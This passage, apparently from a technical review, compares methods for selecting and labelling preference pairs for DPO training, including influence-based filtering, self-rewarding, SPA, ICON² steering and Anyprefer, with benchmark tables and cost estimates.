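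A few very large margins can produce that last pattern. If ten test pairs all have a margin of 0.5, the average loss is 0.47. If the model then becomes extremely confident about two of them, with margins of 6, and gets the other eight wrong, with margins of −0.5, the average margin rises to 0.8, but the average loss also rises, to 0.78.

Zhang and colleagues blame the validation labels, because if some are wrong, a pair can get a high score by agreeing with the mistakes. Their mathematical argument shows that these mistakes make the top of the ranking less reliable, but it doesn't explain why the middle should be better. In the simplest case, with normally distributed influence and errors, the top pairs would be less useful than their scores suggest but still more useful on average than the middle ones. A more likely reason is that influence describes only one small training step. The experiment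 took many, and pairs that all push the model strongly in the same direction may soon push it too far.

### Two cheaper scores

Calculating exact influence for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one high-end GPU, even for the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Zhang and colleagues therefore use two substitutes, which together took five minutes.

The loss difference, or LossDiff, compares the target with a copy that has had further training on the validation pairs:

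$$\text{LossDiff}(d) = \ell(\theta; d) - \ell(\theta_{\text{val}}; d)$$

If that training also reduced the loss on pair $d$, training on the pair moves the model in the same direction as training on the validation data. For a copy that took one small step of size $\eta$, the difference is approximately $\eta\, I(d)$.

The other substitute, the pair's implicit reward margin in the partly trained target model, needs no validation data. Its correlation with influence was 0.67 early in the small Llama's training but only 0.06 after five epochs (passes through the data), so it matters when the margin is measured.

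The combined method, LossDiff-IRM, has four steps:

1. Train the target on all the training pairs for one epoch.
2. Train a copy of it on the validation pairs.
3. Score every training pair in both ways and keep those in the middle range of both scores.
4. Train the target on the remaining pairs for two epochs.

For Llama-3.1-8B, each filter removes the pairs with the top and bottom 10% of scores, and 64% of pairs remain after both. Two unrelated filters would leave the same share, so these filters seem to remove largely different pairs, although both scores are meant to approximate influence.

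### How much the selection helped

The main experiments used 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs for training and 12,227 for validation. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and three older Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the method kept between 52% and 64% of the pairs. A language model judged each trained model's answers against those of the same model before preference training. These are Llama's win rates after DPO:

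| Pairs used | Share kept | UltraFeedback test | AlpacaEval | Vicuna-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.6% | 78.4% | 73.8% |
| Random selection | 64% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| Filtered by GPT-4 score | 64% | 80.6% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Filtered by a reward model | 64% | 82.7% | 83.8% | 76.9% |
| LossDiff-IRM | 64% | 84.0% | 87.1% | 86.9% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.42% for Llama over training on all the data. In percentage points, the average gain across four benchmarks was 8.8 for Llama, 6.9 for Qwen and 11 to 12 for the Pythia models.

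LossDiff-IRM's advantage over the outside filters is harder to interpret, because the methods differ both in whether they use the target model and in which part of their range they keep. The GPT-4 and reward-model filters ranked pairs by the difference between the two responses' scores and apparently kept the largest differences, while LossDiff-IRM keeps the middle of its range. A fairer test would have the outside filters keep the middle of their ranges too. If they then worked as well as LossDiff-IRM, the gain would come from avoiding extremes, and the filter would not need to use the target model. The reward model was also small, with 1.4 billion parameters, so a better one might close some of the gap.

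The target model's own margin contributed little to Llama's gain. Filtering by the margin alone gave a 77.3% win rate on AlpacaEval, slightly below training on all the data, while filtering by LossDiff alone gave 84.4%. LossDiff depends on GPT-4's labels for the validation pairs, so this "model-specific" selection still relies heavily on an outside judge. For the smallest Pythia model, however, the two scores worked about equally well on their own.

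Choosing pairs from a fixed dataset also isn't always better than making new ones. Zhang and colleagues compared their method, LossDiff-IRM, with RS-DPO, in which the target model generates several responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them to form pairs. LossDiff-IRM did better for Llama on all four benchmarks, but for Qwen each method did better on two.

### Do the rejected pairs do harm?

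Zhang and colleagues also trained the two 8-billion-parameter models on only the pairs their method had rejected. They used DPO and SLiC, a similar method that stops widening a pair's margin once it reaches a set value. They compared each resulting model with its starting model on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, they report that the model trained on rejected pairs won more than half the time, with win rates between 54.8% and 64.3%.

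The exception was Qwen's 46.9% on Vicuna-Bench (the result is under DPO in the paper's table but under SLiC in its text). That benchmark has only 80 prompts, so chance could easily explain a result three points below 50%. Overall, the rejected pairs were worse training data, but they still improved the models.

Some individual pairs could still be harmful, since a useful majority would hide them in the average. The rejected pairs also did harm in a weaker sense, because adding them to the selected ones lowered Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval from 87.1% to 78.4%. A developer who already has better pairs should therefore leave them out. The clearest sign of absolute harm is that test loss rose after training on low-influence pairs. However, that experiment measured how well the small models ranked given responses, and a model can get worse at ranking while its own answers improve.

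Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, also found little sign of harm. They used DPO to train each of four models separately on 21 kinds of pair, including pairs whose two responses were nearly equal in quality. None of the 84 resulting models did worse than the model it started from.

### The missing test

Zhang and colleagues report no experiment that tests whether pairs that suit one model are bad for another. A researcher could test this by selecting pairs separately for Llama and Qwen, then training each model on both selections. If the value of a pair depends strongly on the model, each model should do clearly better on its own selection. If both models do better on the same selection, or equally well on either, one good filter would work for both.

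Instead, they measure how much the selections overlap, and find more overlap between the Pythia models than between models from different families. Low overlap doesn't prove that swapping the selections would hurt, because the pairs that differ might be almost equally useful. The overlap also needs a baseline, since two random selections that each keep 64% of the data would share about 64% of their pairs.

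*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) comes closer to the missing test by using one model to choose preference pairs for another. The method calculates each pair's implicit reward margin using a preference-trained model and an earlier checkpoint of that model, then keeps the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins.

Qi and colleagues selected pairs from the Skywork preference dataset with three different scoring models and used each selection to train a reward model built on Gemma-2-2b-it. The reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench was 75.9% with pairs selected using a Llama 3 model, 75.0% using Tülu 3 and 74.9% using Gemma-2-2b-it itself. A random 10% of pairs gave 71.9%. Selecting pairs with the model being trained therefore brought no advantage. Qi and colleagues infer that largely the same pairs are difficult for different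 models. The experiment trained only one small model, and trained it to score responses, so the result might differ for a model trained with DPO to write them.

*Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite, though it selects example answers for supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs. The method briefly trains a vision-language model on a batch of examples, measures how much the loss on each one falls, and then discards that training. A small scoring model learns to predict which examples the vision-language model learns from fastest. The final selection combines this score with an outside judge's rating of quality and a measure of diversity.

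When they took these measurements from a copy of the target that had already trained on 5% of the data, the selected examples became less useful. As a percentage of the performance from training on the full dataset, the results changed as follows:

| Share of examples selected | Scores from the original target | Scores from the slightly trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100.8 | 93.2 |
| 10% | 102.6 | 97.8 |
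| 15% | 102.7 | 101.7 |

If even a little training changes which examples suit a model, examples chosen using a different model should be an even less reliable fit. But at the 10% budget, selecting by the target model's signal on its own scored 92.3, below the 95.3 from random selection, because it favoured easy examples. Selecting for quality and diversity without that signal scored 100.2, and adding it raised the score by 2.4 points.

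### Why the advice on easy and hard pairs conflicts

Developers get contradictory advice on how different the two responses in a pair should be. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) recommends another method, choosing prompts whose responses are all good and score about the same.

| Work | Who or what scores the data | What to keep |
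|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The target and a copy trained on validation pairs | The middle of both scores |
| Qi and colleagues | Another model with preference training | The 10% with the lowest margins |
| Xiao and colleagues | A reward model | A wide gap, though not the widest |
| *Alignment Data Map* | GPT-4, a reward model, or similarity to a GPT-4o answer | High average scores with little variation |

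Part of the conflict arises because the methods measure different things. Xiao and colleagues had the model being trained write 200 responses to every prompt, scored them with a reward model, and built pairs from responses at different points in the range of scores. The best pairs usually combined a chosen response two standard deviations above the average with a rejected response two below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these pairs gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval. The win rate fell to 34.6% when the rejected response was one standard deviation above the average. The chosen response was equally good in both cases, so the narrower gap caused the drop.

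Training on pairs of the best and worst of the 200 responses scored about three points below the best result, even though it reduced the training loss the most. The target model had probably learned to recognise unusually bad answers that it seldom writes.

The Alignment Data Map deals with a different kind of variation, because UltraFeedback's responses come from models of very different strength. The widest differences often involve a poor answer from a weak model. The map's main version removes the third of prompts with the most variation, then keeps the half of the remaining prompts with the higher average scores. This limits the gap only mildly, so many pairs still have a clear winner.

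The quality requirement accounts for much of the method's benefit. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on a random half of the low-variation data, it won 13.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 17.7% for the high-quality half and 18.2% for the full dataset. Their method clearly beat the full dataset only with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. It can therefore be sensible to choose either pairs of the target model's own responses with wide gaps between them or good responses from a mixed pool.

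Zhang and Qi disagree more directly. Qi and colleagues keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest signed margins, starting with those on which the scoring model disagrees most strongly with the label. Zhang and colleagues discard the tenth with the lowest margins under the target model. Qi and colleagues argue that DPO learns most from pairs with margins near zero, because it gives them more weight than pairs with large positive margins. But those margins come from the scoring model. In a new target, every pair starts with a margin of zero and the same weight, so the argument doesn't show that the target will learn more from these pairs.

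Neither result is strong enough to settle the question. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, filtering by the target's margin alone made hardly any difference for Llama. In Qi and colleagues' DPO experiments on four datasets, training on a random 10% of the pairs raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 2.6% to between 16.6% and 19.6%, and training on selected pairs instead added only 0.9 to 1.3 points. Selecting hard pairs also made the reward model worse at judging reasoning. Its accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions was 83.5% when trained on the full Skywork dataset, 63.4% with a random tenth and 61.4% with the selected pairs.

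Developers have good reason to avoid pairs whose responses are nearly equal in quality and pairs in which one response is absurdly bad. Between those extremes, there is better evidence for choosing pairs by the quality of their responses than by how difficult they are for a particular model.

### Selecting pairs is separate from labelling them

Zhang and colleagues kept GPT-4's labels on the training pairs in all their experiments, and used their method only to select which pairs the target model should learn from. The method's success supports the idea that some pairs suit a model better than others, but gives no reason to prefer the target as a labeller. A developer could apply the same selection to human-labelled pairs.

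Selecting pairs costs more with human labels than with labels from a language model. LossDiff-IRM can only be applied once the chosen response in each pair is labelled, so a developer also pays for labels on pairs that are then discarded. For Llama, about 17,600 training pairs went unused, and the 12,227 validation pairs were used only to guide selection. Labelling these two groups would cost $39,000 to $46,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimated price for human labels, or about $300 with a language model at one cent per pair.

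The validation labels don't need to be very accurate. With 40% of them deliberately reversed, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval was still 80.4%, two points higher than when it was trained on all the data. A developer who has paid for human training labels could therefore try cheap model labels for validation. The Alignment Data Map could save more. It scores responses before anyone has compared them, so people would need to label only the third of the data it selects.

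## Can the target model label its own preference data?

A target model can label its own responses in several ways. It can score them when prompted to, or a program can compare how much training has raised the probability of each one. Developers can also steer the model to write one better and one worse response, so the pair needs no judging. If outside labellers miss something about the target model, these methods should work especially well, because both the responses and the judgements come from that model.

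### Scoring by prompt

The best-known method is from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted a labeller that would improve along with the model being trained. They started with Llama 2 70B and two small sets of human data, one of 3,200 example answers and one of 1,630 examples of judging. To build the judging examples, they had a fine-tuned copy of the model write scores and reasons for responses that humans had ranked, and kept those where the scores gave the same order as the human ranking.

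After fine-tuning the model on both sets, they ran rounds of four steps:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
2. The target writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The target scores each response out of 5, with one point for each of five criteria, such as relevance. It does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, unless they tie. The target trains on these pairs with DPO, and the resulting model starts the next round.

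The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. On AlpacaEval, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the first-round model won 55.5% and lost 11.7% against the starting model, and the second-round model won 47.7% and lost 12.5% against the first-round model.

The method did not improve mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that it mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes the lack of improvement in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

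The method also used more outside judgement than its name suggests. In addition to the human data, it used Claude 2 to help decide when to stop training, by comparing the model's answers every 200 steps with those from the previous checkpoint.

### Spreading a few labels through the model's probabilities

A judging prompt works only if the model is good at following it, which smaller models often are not. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, use DPO's implicit reward instead. Their method, SPA, first trains a fine-tuned Mistral 7B with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. The target then writes two responses to each new prompt, and SPA chooses the one with the higher value of

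$$\log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the model from the previous round and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the model from before any preference training. If the value is 3 for response A and 1 for response B, SPA chooses A, even if B is still the more probable text. The change since the start reflects what the model learned from the 2,000 labels, and SPA applies it to pairs that nobody has labelled.

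With $\beta = 0.1$, this example gives a margin of 0.2 and a confidence of only 55%. For the 10% of pairs with the lowest confidence, SPA gives the opposite label a weight of 10%. It measures confidence by exaggerating the current model's departure from the reference model, to approximate a model with more preference training. These refinements raised the final length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.4% to 15.4%.

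That final figure came after three rounds and about 58,000 new prompts. Training on the 2,000 labels alone had given 9.0%. Zephyr-7B-β, which has the same base model and learned from all of UltraFeedback's labels, scored 11.8%. But Zephyr was trained on other models' responses, while SPA trained the target model on its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

Kim and colleagues describe the 2,000 labels as human, but they come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. SPA therefore shows how to make more use of a small number of labels from a strong external model. Human annotators might provide 2,000 labels for $2,600 to $3,100, at Banerjee and colleagues' estimated price. The win rate after two rounds rose with the share of the dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, from 10.4% with 0.8% labelled to 16.2% with 3.3% and 18.5% with 10%.

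The researchers also tried SPA without seed labels. They used Mistral's released chat model as the target and its base model as $\pi_{\text{init}}$, so the implicit reward reflected whatever the chat model had learned from its developer's training. The chat model's win rate rose from 10.1% to 11.6%.

### Steering the model to write both responses

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ICON²*, do without a judge. They look for directions in the model's activations that correspond to qualities people want, then use those directions to control what the model writes:

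1. The researchers write pairs of opposite instructions, such as "You are an honest assistant" and "You are a dishonest assistant". The pairs cover honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and general quality.
2. They run 1,024 prompts through the model under each instruction and record its activations at every layer. The main direction in which the two sets differ becomes the direction for that quality.
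3. The model writes a million prompts of its own. It does this when it receives only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The researchers keep the 100,000 prompts whose activations align best with one of the directions.
4. For each prompt, the model writes the chosen response while a program adds the matching direction to its middle layers, and the rejected response while the program subtracts it.

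One round of DPO on these pairs gave the following win rates, with a length correction on AlpacaEval:

| Preference data | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 2.7% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| UltraFeedback, labelled by GPT-4 | 12.7% | 9.5% | 16.3% | 11.2% |
| Target's responses, labelled by a reward model | 16.5% | 13.9% | 17.2% | 15.3% |
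| Self-rewarding | 16.0% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 14.7% |
| ICON² | 23.2% | 16.4% | 20.0% | 17.0% |

Part of ICON²'s lead may come from its prompts. When Chen and colleagues used the same 20,000 prompts for both methods, Llama 3 8B scored 18.0% with steered pairs and 16.0% with pairs the reward model picked. This two-point gap is a better estimate of what steering adds than the nearly seven-point gap in the table.

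ICON² needs no preference labels, but people still decide what counts as good when they write the opposing instructions. ICON² also recommends using reward scores to choose which layers to steer and how strongly.

ICON² argues against simply telling the model to be helpful for one response and unhelpful for the other, because the model might then learn surface differences, such as polite phrases in every chosen response. The concern is reasonable, but ICON²'s steering directions come from instructions of the same kind, so steered responses could contain some of the same cues.

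### Errors that the model cannot detect

The main weakness of self-labelling is that the same weights produce the responses and the labels. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 60% of its answers and Canberra in 40%. Two of its answers will differ 48% of the time. If it also scores Sydney higher whenever it compares the two, it will label the wrong answer as better in all of those pairs. If training then raises Sydney's share to 90%, only 18% of new pairs will contain both cities, so even a perfect labeller would have far fewer pairs to correct the mistake with.

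The same process helps when the model is usually right and recognises the right answer, because it makes good answers more consistent. This fits the results of Yuan and colleagues, who found gains on most everyday requests but none in mathematics. They averaged several scores for each response, but averaging can't correct a consistent error.

Matters of taste, such as answer length, can also drift. A self-labelling model that prefers longer answers selects for length in every round, starting from answers that are already longer. The average length of the SPA model's answers rose from 901 characters before preference training to 1,802 after training on the seed labels, then to 2,150 and 2,749 after the first and second rounds of self-labelling.

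Longer answers made the results look better than they were. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on the seed labels alone gave an ordinary AlpacaEval win rate of 25.4%, and SPA raised this to 34.8%. After correction for length, the win rate rose only from 24.2% to 25.0%. Kim and colleagues tried subtracting a length penalty from the implicit reward. For Mistral, this reduced the average answer length after two rounds to 2,448 characters, but the length-corrected win rate also fell, from 16.2% to 14.5%.

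Self-rewarding can also fail on a small model. In *Anyprefer*, Zhou and colleagues tested it on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 5.2% to 3.3%, and accuracy on school mathematics barely changed, rising from 22.4% to 23.2%. Mathematics accuracy reached 27.2% when they used correct answers as the chosen responses, so bad labels were probably part of the problem. Self-rewarding was a baseline for their own method, so they may have put less effort into tuning it. It worked much better in the ICON² experiments on Llama 3 8B, where the model compared two responses instead of scoring each out of 5. That model also had no earlier preference training, which left more room for improvement.

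### Judging the judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to improve the model's judging as well as its answers. The model evaluates its own judgements, and the better and worse ones form preference pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on pairs of answers and pairs of judgements in the first two rounds, and only on pairs of answers in the third.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B, meta-rewarding averaged 53.7% on three sets of mathematics and science questions, and self-rewarding averaged 51.3%. But they appear to have given the meta-rewarding version correct answers where these were available. Self-rewarding with correct answers averaged 52.5%, so judging the judgements may add only about one point.

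Another remedy is to check whether labels are stable. CREAM, short for *Consistency Regularized Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), compares how successive versions of the target rank the same responses and relies less on labels where they disagree. This should catch labels that change by chance between rounds, but it can't catch the Sydney error because both versions would rank Sydney first.

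Meta-rewarding has a similar limit. A model may learn to reject a judgement that contradicts itself or ignores the criteria, but it gains no new information about Australia. Correcting a factual mistake requires a reference answer, a tool, a person or a different model.

### Anyprefer: an outside judge with tools

*Anyprefer* keeps the target as the writer but gives the labelling to GPT-4o. For text, Zhou and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as the target and proceeded as follows:

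1. The target writes five responses to a prompt.
2. Two tools supply information about them. One is a web search, and the other is a reward model that rates the responses.
3. GPT-4o discards any information that looks wrong or irrelevant, then scores each response from 1 to 10 for correctness and helpfulness. The best and worst responses form a pair.
4. GPT-4o scores the pair itself from 1 to 10 for its value as training data.
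5. If that score is below a threshold, the system rewrites the prompts it gives to the target and the judge, and tries again. The target trains with DPO on the pairs that pass.

Zhou and colleagues call GPT-4o in the fourth step a reward model, but it only follows a scoring prompt. The prompt favours rejected responses that stay on topic and are wrong in one respect. For example, if the chosen response says that the capital of France is Paris, "The capital of France is London" is a better rejected response than "France is a country in Europe".

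The tests on Llama 2 7B show how much each part contributed:

| Labels for the target's responses | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average of the three | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 22.4% | 74.3% | 57.7% | 51.48% | 5.2% |
| Self-rewarding | 23.2% | 74.5% | 56.3% | 51.32% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 30.1% | 78.2% | 62.4% | 56.88% | 4.0% |
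| GPT-4o with tools | 37.5% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 59.88% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o with tools and feedback | 38.1% | 80.3% | 64.7% | 61.03% | 19.3% |

On mathematics and science, the model scored 5.6 points higher with GPT-4o alone as the judge than with self-rewarding. Tools added another 3.0 points on average, and feedback from the pair scores added 1.2. On chat, however, GPT-4o alone left the model below its starting point, and almost all the gain came when tools were added. One of those tools is a reward model, so a second outside labeller may account for much of that gain.

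The researchers also measured the judge's accuracy on images, where its tools detect, outline and caption objects. People checked 100 examples produced with tools and feedback and 100 produced without them. The judge was right 89.6% of the time with them and 67.2% without. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers hand-picked different examples for each set, so one set may have been harder.

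Having GPT-4o score the finished pairs isn't an independent check, because GPT-4o is also the judge and may miss the same mistakes when it scores. Zhou and colleagues report that the average pair score rose over three rounds along with the target model's performance. This is weak support, since any two quantities that rise over three rounds will appear to be related.

For medical images, the target model writes only the rejected responses. The chosen responses are reference answers from existing datasets, because current medical models could not write good enough ones. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about radiology images rose from 63.6% to 72.1%, compared with 66.3% for self-rewarding when it also used reference answers as the chosen responses. The right answers came from outside the model in both cases, so neither result shows that a model can improve using only its own judgement.

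The tests in *Anyprefer* vary the tools, the feedback, whose prompt the system rewrites, and which responses form a pair, but none changes only who writes the responses. In the pairing test, on LLaVA-W, pairing the best response with the worst scored 69.2. Replacing the worst response with the middle one gave 68.5, and replacing the best with the middle one gave 66.8. These gaps are small for such a short benchmark, but they fit the earlier evidence that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

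### How many rounds help?

These results count only rounds of DPO on new pairs. The figures for Llama 3 come from a version of self-rewarding with a control on length, which *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used as a baseline:

| Work and target | Measure | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | AlpacaEval | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% | — | — |
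| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, baseline, Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 22.9% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 9.0% | 11.9% | 16.2% | 15.4% | — |
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | School mathematics | 22.4% | 38.1% | 39.0% | 41.3% | — |

Two or three rounds usually helped, and there is little evidence for going further. The Llama 3 baseline gained about four points in each of its first three rounds but only 0.6 in the fourth. Its answers stayed about the same length throughout, so a growing preference for length doesn't explain the smaller gain.

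The fall in SPA's length-corrected win rate in the third round is small enough to be chance. When Kim and colleagues repeated the first two rounds with three different sets of seed labels, the win rates ranged from 13.8% to 16.4%. The ordinary win rate, which isn't corrected for length, rose from 19.9% to 21.1% in the third round, so a developer using only that measure would have seen an improvement. The researchers stopped after two rounds for their larger models and reported only one for the smaller Phi-2, because they saw no clear gains from continuing.

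*Anyprefer* made most of its progress on mathematics in the first round, even with an outside judge. Later rounds mattered more when Zhou and colleagues trained a model to control a simulated robot arm. The model's average success rate on four tasks rose from 27.5% to 32%, then to 40% and 43.5%. Each task had only 50 trials. GPT-4o also helped to score the movements, so this result is not evidence about self-labelling.

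A developer can't choose the number of rounds from these figures alone, because the rounds differ in size. SPA used 8,000 new prompts in its first round and 30,000 in its third. It is safer to stop once scores no longer improve on an evaluation that the target model doesn't help grade.

### Do the target's own labels suit it better?

Several of these experiments compare the target's own labels with an outside labeller's on responses that the target wrote:

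| Target | Outside labeller | Measure | Own labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | PairRM, a reward model | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 15.1% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM, a reward model | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 10.4% | 10.2% |
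| Qwen2.5 14B | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 21.9% | 20.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | GPT-4o | Mathematics and science | 51.3% | 56.9% |

The target model's own labels did better in three rows and worse in three. In the four comparisons with ArmoRM, the scores differ by a point or less, which is too little to distinguish from chance on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The clearest gap is on questions with right answers, where GPT-4o's labels did better.

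The Mistral result is the best evidence for self-labelling. Kim and colleagues started each run from the same first-round SPA model and changed only the labelling method. They suggest that PairRM did worse because the target's responses had become less like the text PairRM was trained on, while the implicit reward was updated along with the target. That advantage comes from updating the labeller, which a developer could also do with an outside reward model by training it on new labels.

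How Kim and colleagues extracted the model's preferences mattered as much as whose preferences they were. Labelling pairs by the target's raw probabilities, the most literal measure of what it prefers to write, gave a win rate of 12.8%, lower than with PairRM. The implicit reward, which compares those probabilities with the initial model's, worked better because it measures what the model had learned from GPT-4's seed labels.

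In the ICON² experiments, both sets of labels on the target's own responses outperformed UltraFeedback, though the prompts may also have differed. That advantage doesn't depend on who labels the responses, so the case for self-labelling is strongest when the target judges as well as any other model available to the developer.

### What self-labelling saves, and what a check costs

Chen and colleagues estimate the cost of building a dataset with Llama 3 8B, apparently for 100,000 prompts. Self-rewarding took 123.8 GPU hours to write the responses and 15.6 to judge them, for a total of $287, of which judging was about $32. The same labels would cost $1,000 from an external LLM at one cent per pair, and $130,000 to $155,000 from human annotators. Self-labelling therefore saves less than $1,000 compared with an external LLM, though it also avoids the licence terms of a proprietary judge. Labelling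 with a ready-made reward model is cheaper still, at 7.2 GPU hours or about $15.

ICON² has a reported cost of $149, 48% less than self-rewarding, because it generates only two responses per prompt. That figure includes 8.6 GPU hours to score 100,000 prompts against the directions. But the method selects those prompts from a million, and scoring all of them at the same rate would take 86 GPU hours. The total would then be about 150 GPU hours, slightly more than self-rewarding needs, not counting the time to generate the million prompts.

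A developer who uses self-labelling can spend some of the savings on an outside check, such as 500 human labels per round for roughly $700. If people agree with the target model on about 70% of pairs, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the check would detect only drops in agreement of about six points or more between rounds.

The sample should include pairs that the target labels with confidence. SPA softens only the least certain labels, so a confident mistake like the one about Sydney would pass through unchanged. People can share a model's bias towards long or agreeable answers, so a developer should also track answer length and test each round's model on questions with known answers.
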